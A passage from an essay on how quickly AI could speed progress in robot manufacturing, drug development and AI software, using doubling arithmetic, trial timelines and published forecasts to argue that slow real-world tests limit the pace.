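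### Factories that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examine how quickly AI could expand industry. They describe a first stage in which AI directs human workers and a later one in which robots also do the physical work. They estimate that, with today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, robots and their factories could build copies of themselves about once a year.

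If the number of robots doubled every year, there would be about a thousand times as many after ten years. If experience made each doubling take 20% less time than the one before, the same growth would take about four and a half years. Forecasts of this kind treat production as an experiment, in which engineers learn from each robot how to build the next one better. The output is also easy to measure, because the goal is more robots and engineers can count them.

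Counting robots does not measure how long they last. Suppose the number of robots doubles every year and a joint wears out after three years. When the first batch fails, seven-eighths of all robots will be less than three years old, and they may all have the same joint. If the number doubled every six months, the share would be 63/64. The faster industry grows, the more it relies on quick tests of durability. Engineers can at least check those tests by running robots until they break.

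Robots would also run biological experiments, but they aren't yet good at much of the work. Jacob Kimmel told Transformer that nobody can reproduce anything like the human hand, and laboratory work involves many small decisions based on faint signals. If robots became skilled enough, they could look after millions more mice, but that would mostly increase throughput.

### Better selection or better proxies

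The three routes look different depending on whether AI improves only the choice of experiments or also the proxies.

| Route | Better selection only | Better proxies as well |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Rapid gains on tasks with a clear score, then a wait for large training runs | Small runs replace many large ones, so progress needs fewer chips |
| Medicine | Better molecules sooner, with the usual doubts about whether the target matters | More drugs work and some trials need fewer patients, but slow diseases still take years |
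| Industry | Faster design of robots and factories, with a risk of copying hidden faults | Quick tests reveal most faults before mass production |

In the typical drug pipeline used earlier, about 11 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials win approval. If AI only found candidates of the same quality sooner, the next 100 would also produce about 11. Getting ten times as many approved drugs would then take ten times as many trials, with correspondingly more patients and money. Better proxies would raise the approval rate, but even perfect ones could raise it only about ninefold, so a tenfold increase in approvals would still need more trials. Amodei is forecasting progress rather than approvals, and a few excellent drugs could be worth more than many ordinary ones. Still, drug companies have more modest aims. According to Newsroom America, Pfizer's chief scientific officer hopes to double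 the number of promising drugs it can successfully test in late-stage studies.

Software could take off while medicine stays slow, because AI companies don't need new medicines to write better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that affect the rest of the economy, and their condition for the software loop includes only the narrow ones. Suppose AI software advances as much in one year as it would otherwise have done in ten. A drug trial that enrolled its first patient on the first day and followed each patient for 52 weeks would still be running at the end of the year. The company might replace its AI several times before the trial produced a result, and the newest version could interpret that result better, but it would have no more patients to learn from. The pace of progress in either field is therefore weak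 evidence about the pace in the other.

Amodei expects self-improving AI to have less effect outside AI research than one might imagine, because it will run into other limits. Some people think even he is too cautious, and that systems far more capable than any person would find ways around those limits that people can't foresee. Nobody can rule this out. In medicine, the most obvious way around them would be a simulation that predicted how a drug affects a patient. AI might build one quickly, but researchers would have to compare its predictions with real patients before relying on it, which would take years for a disease that progresses slowly.
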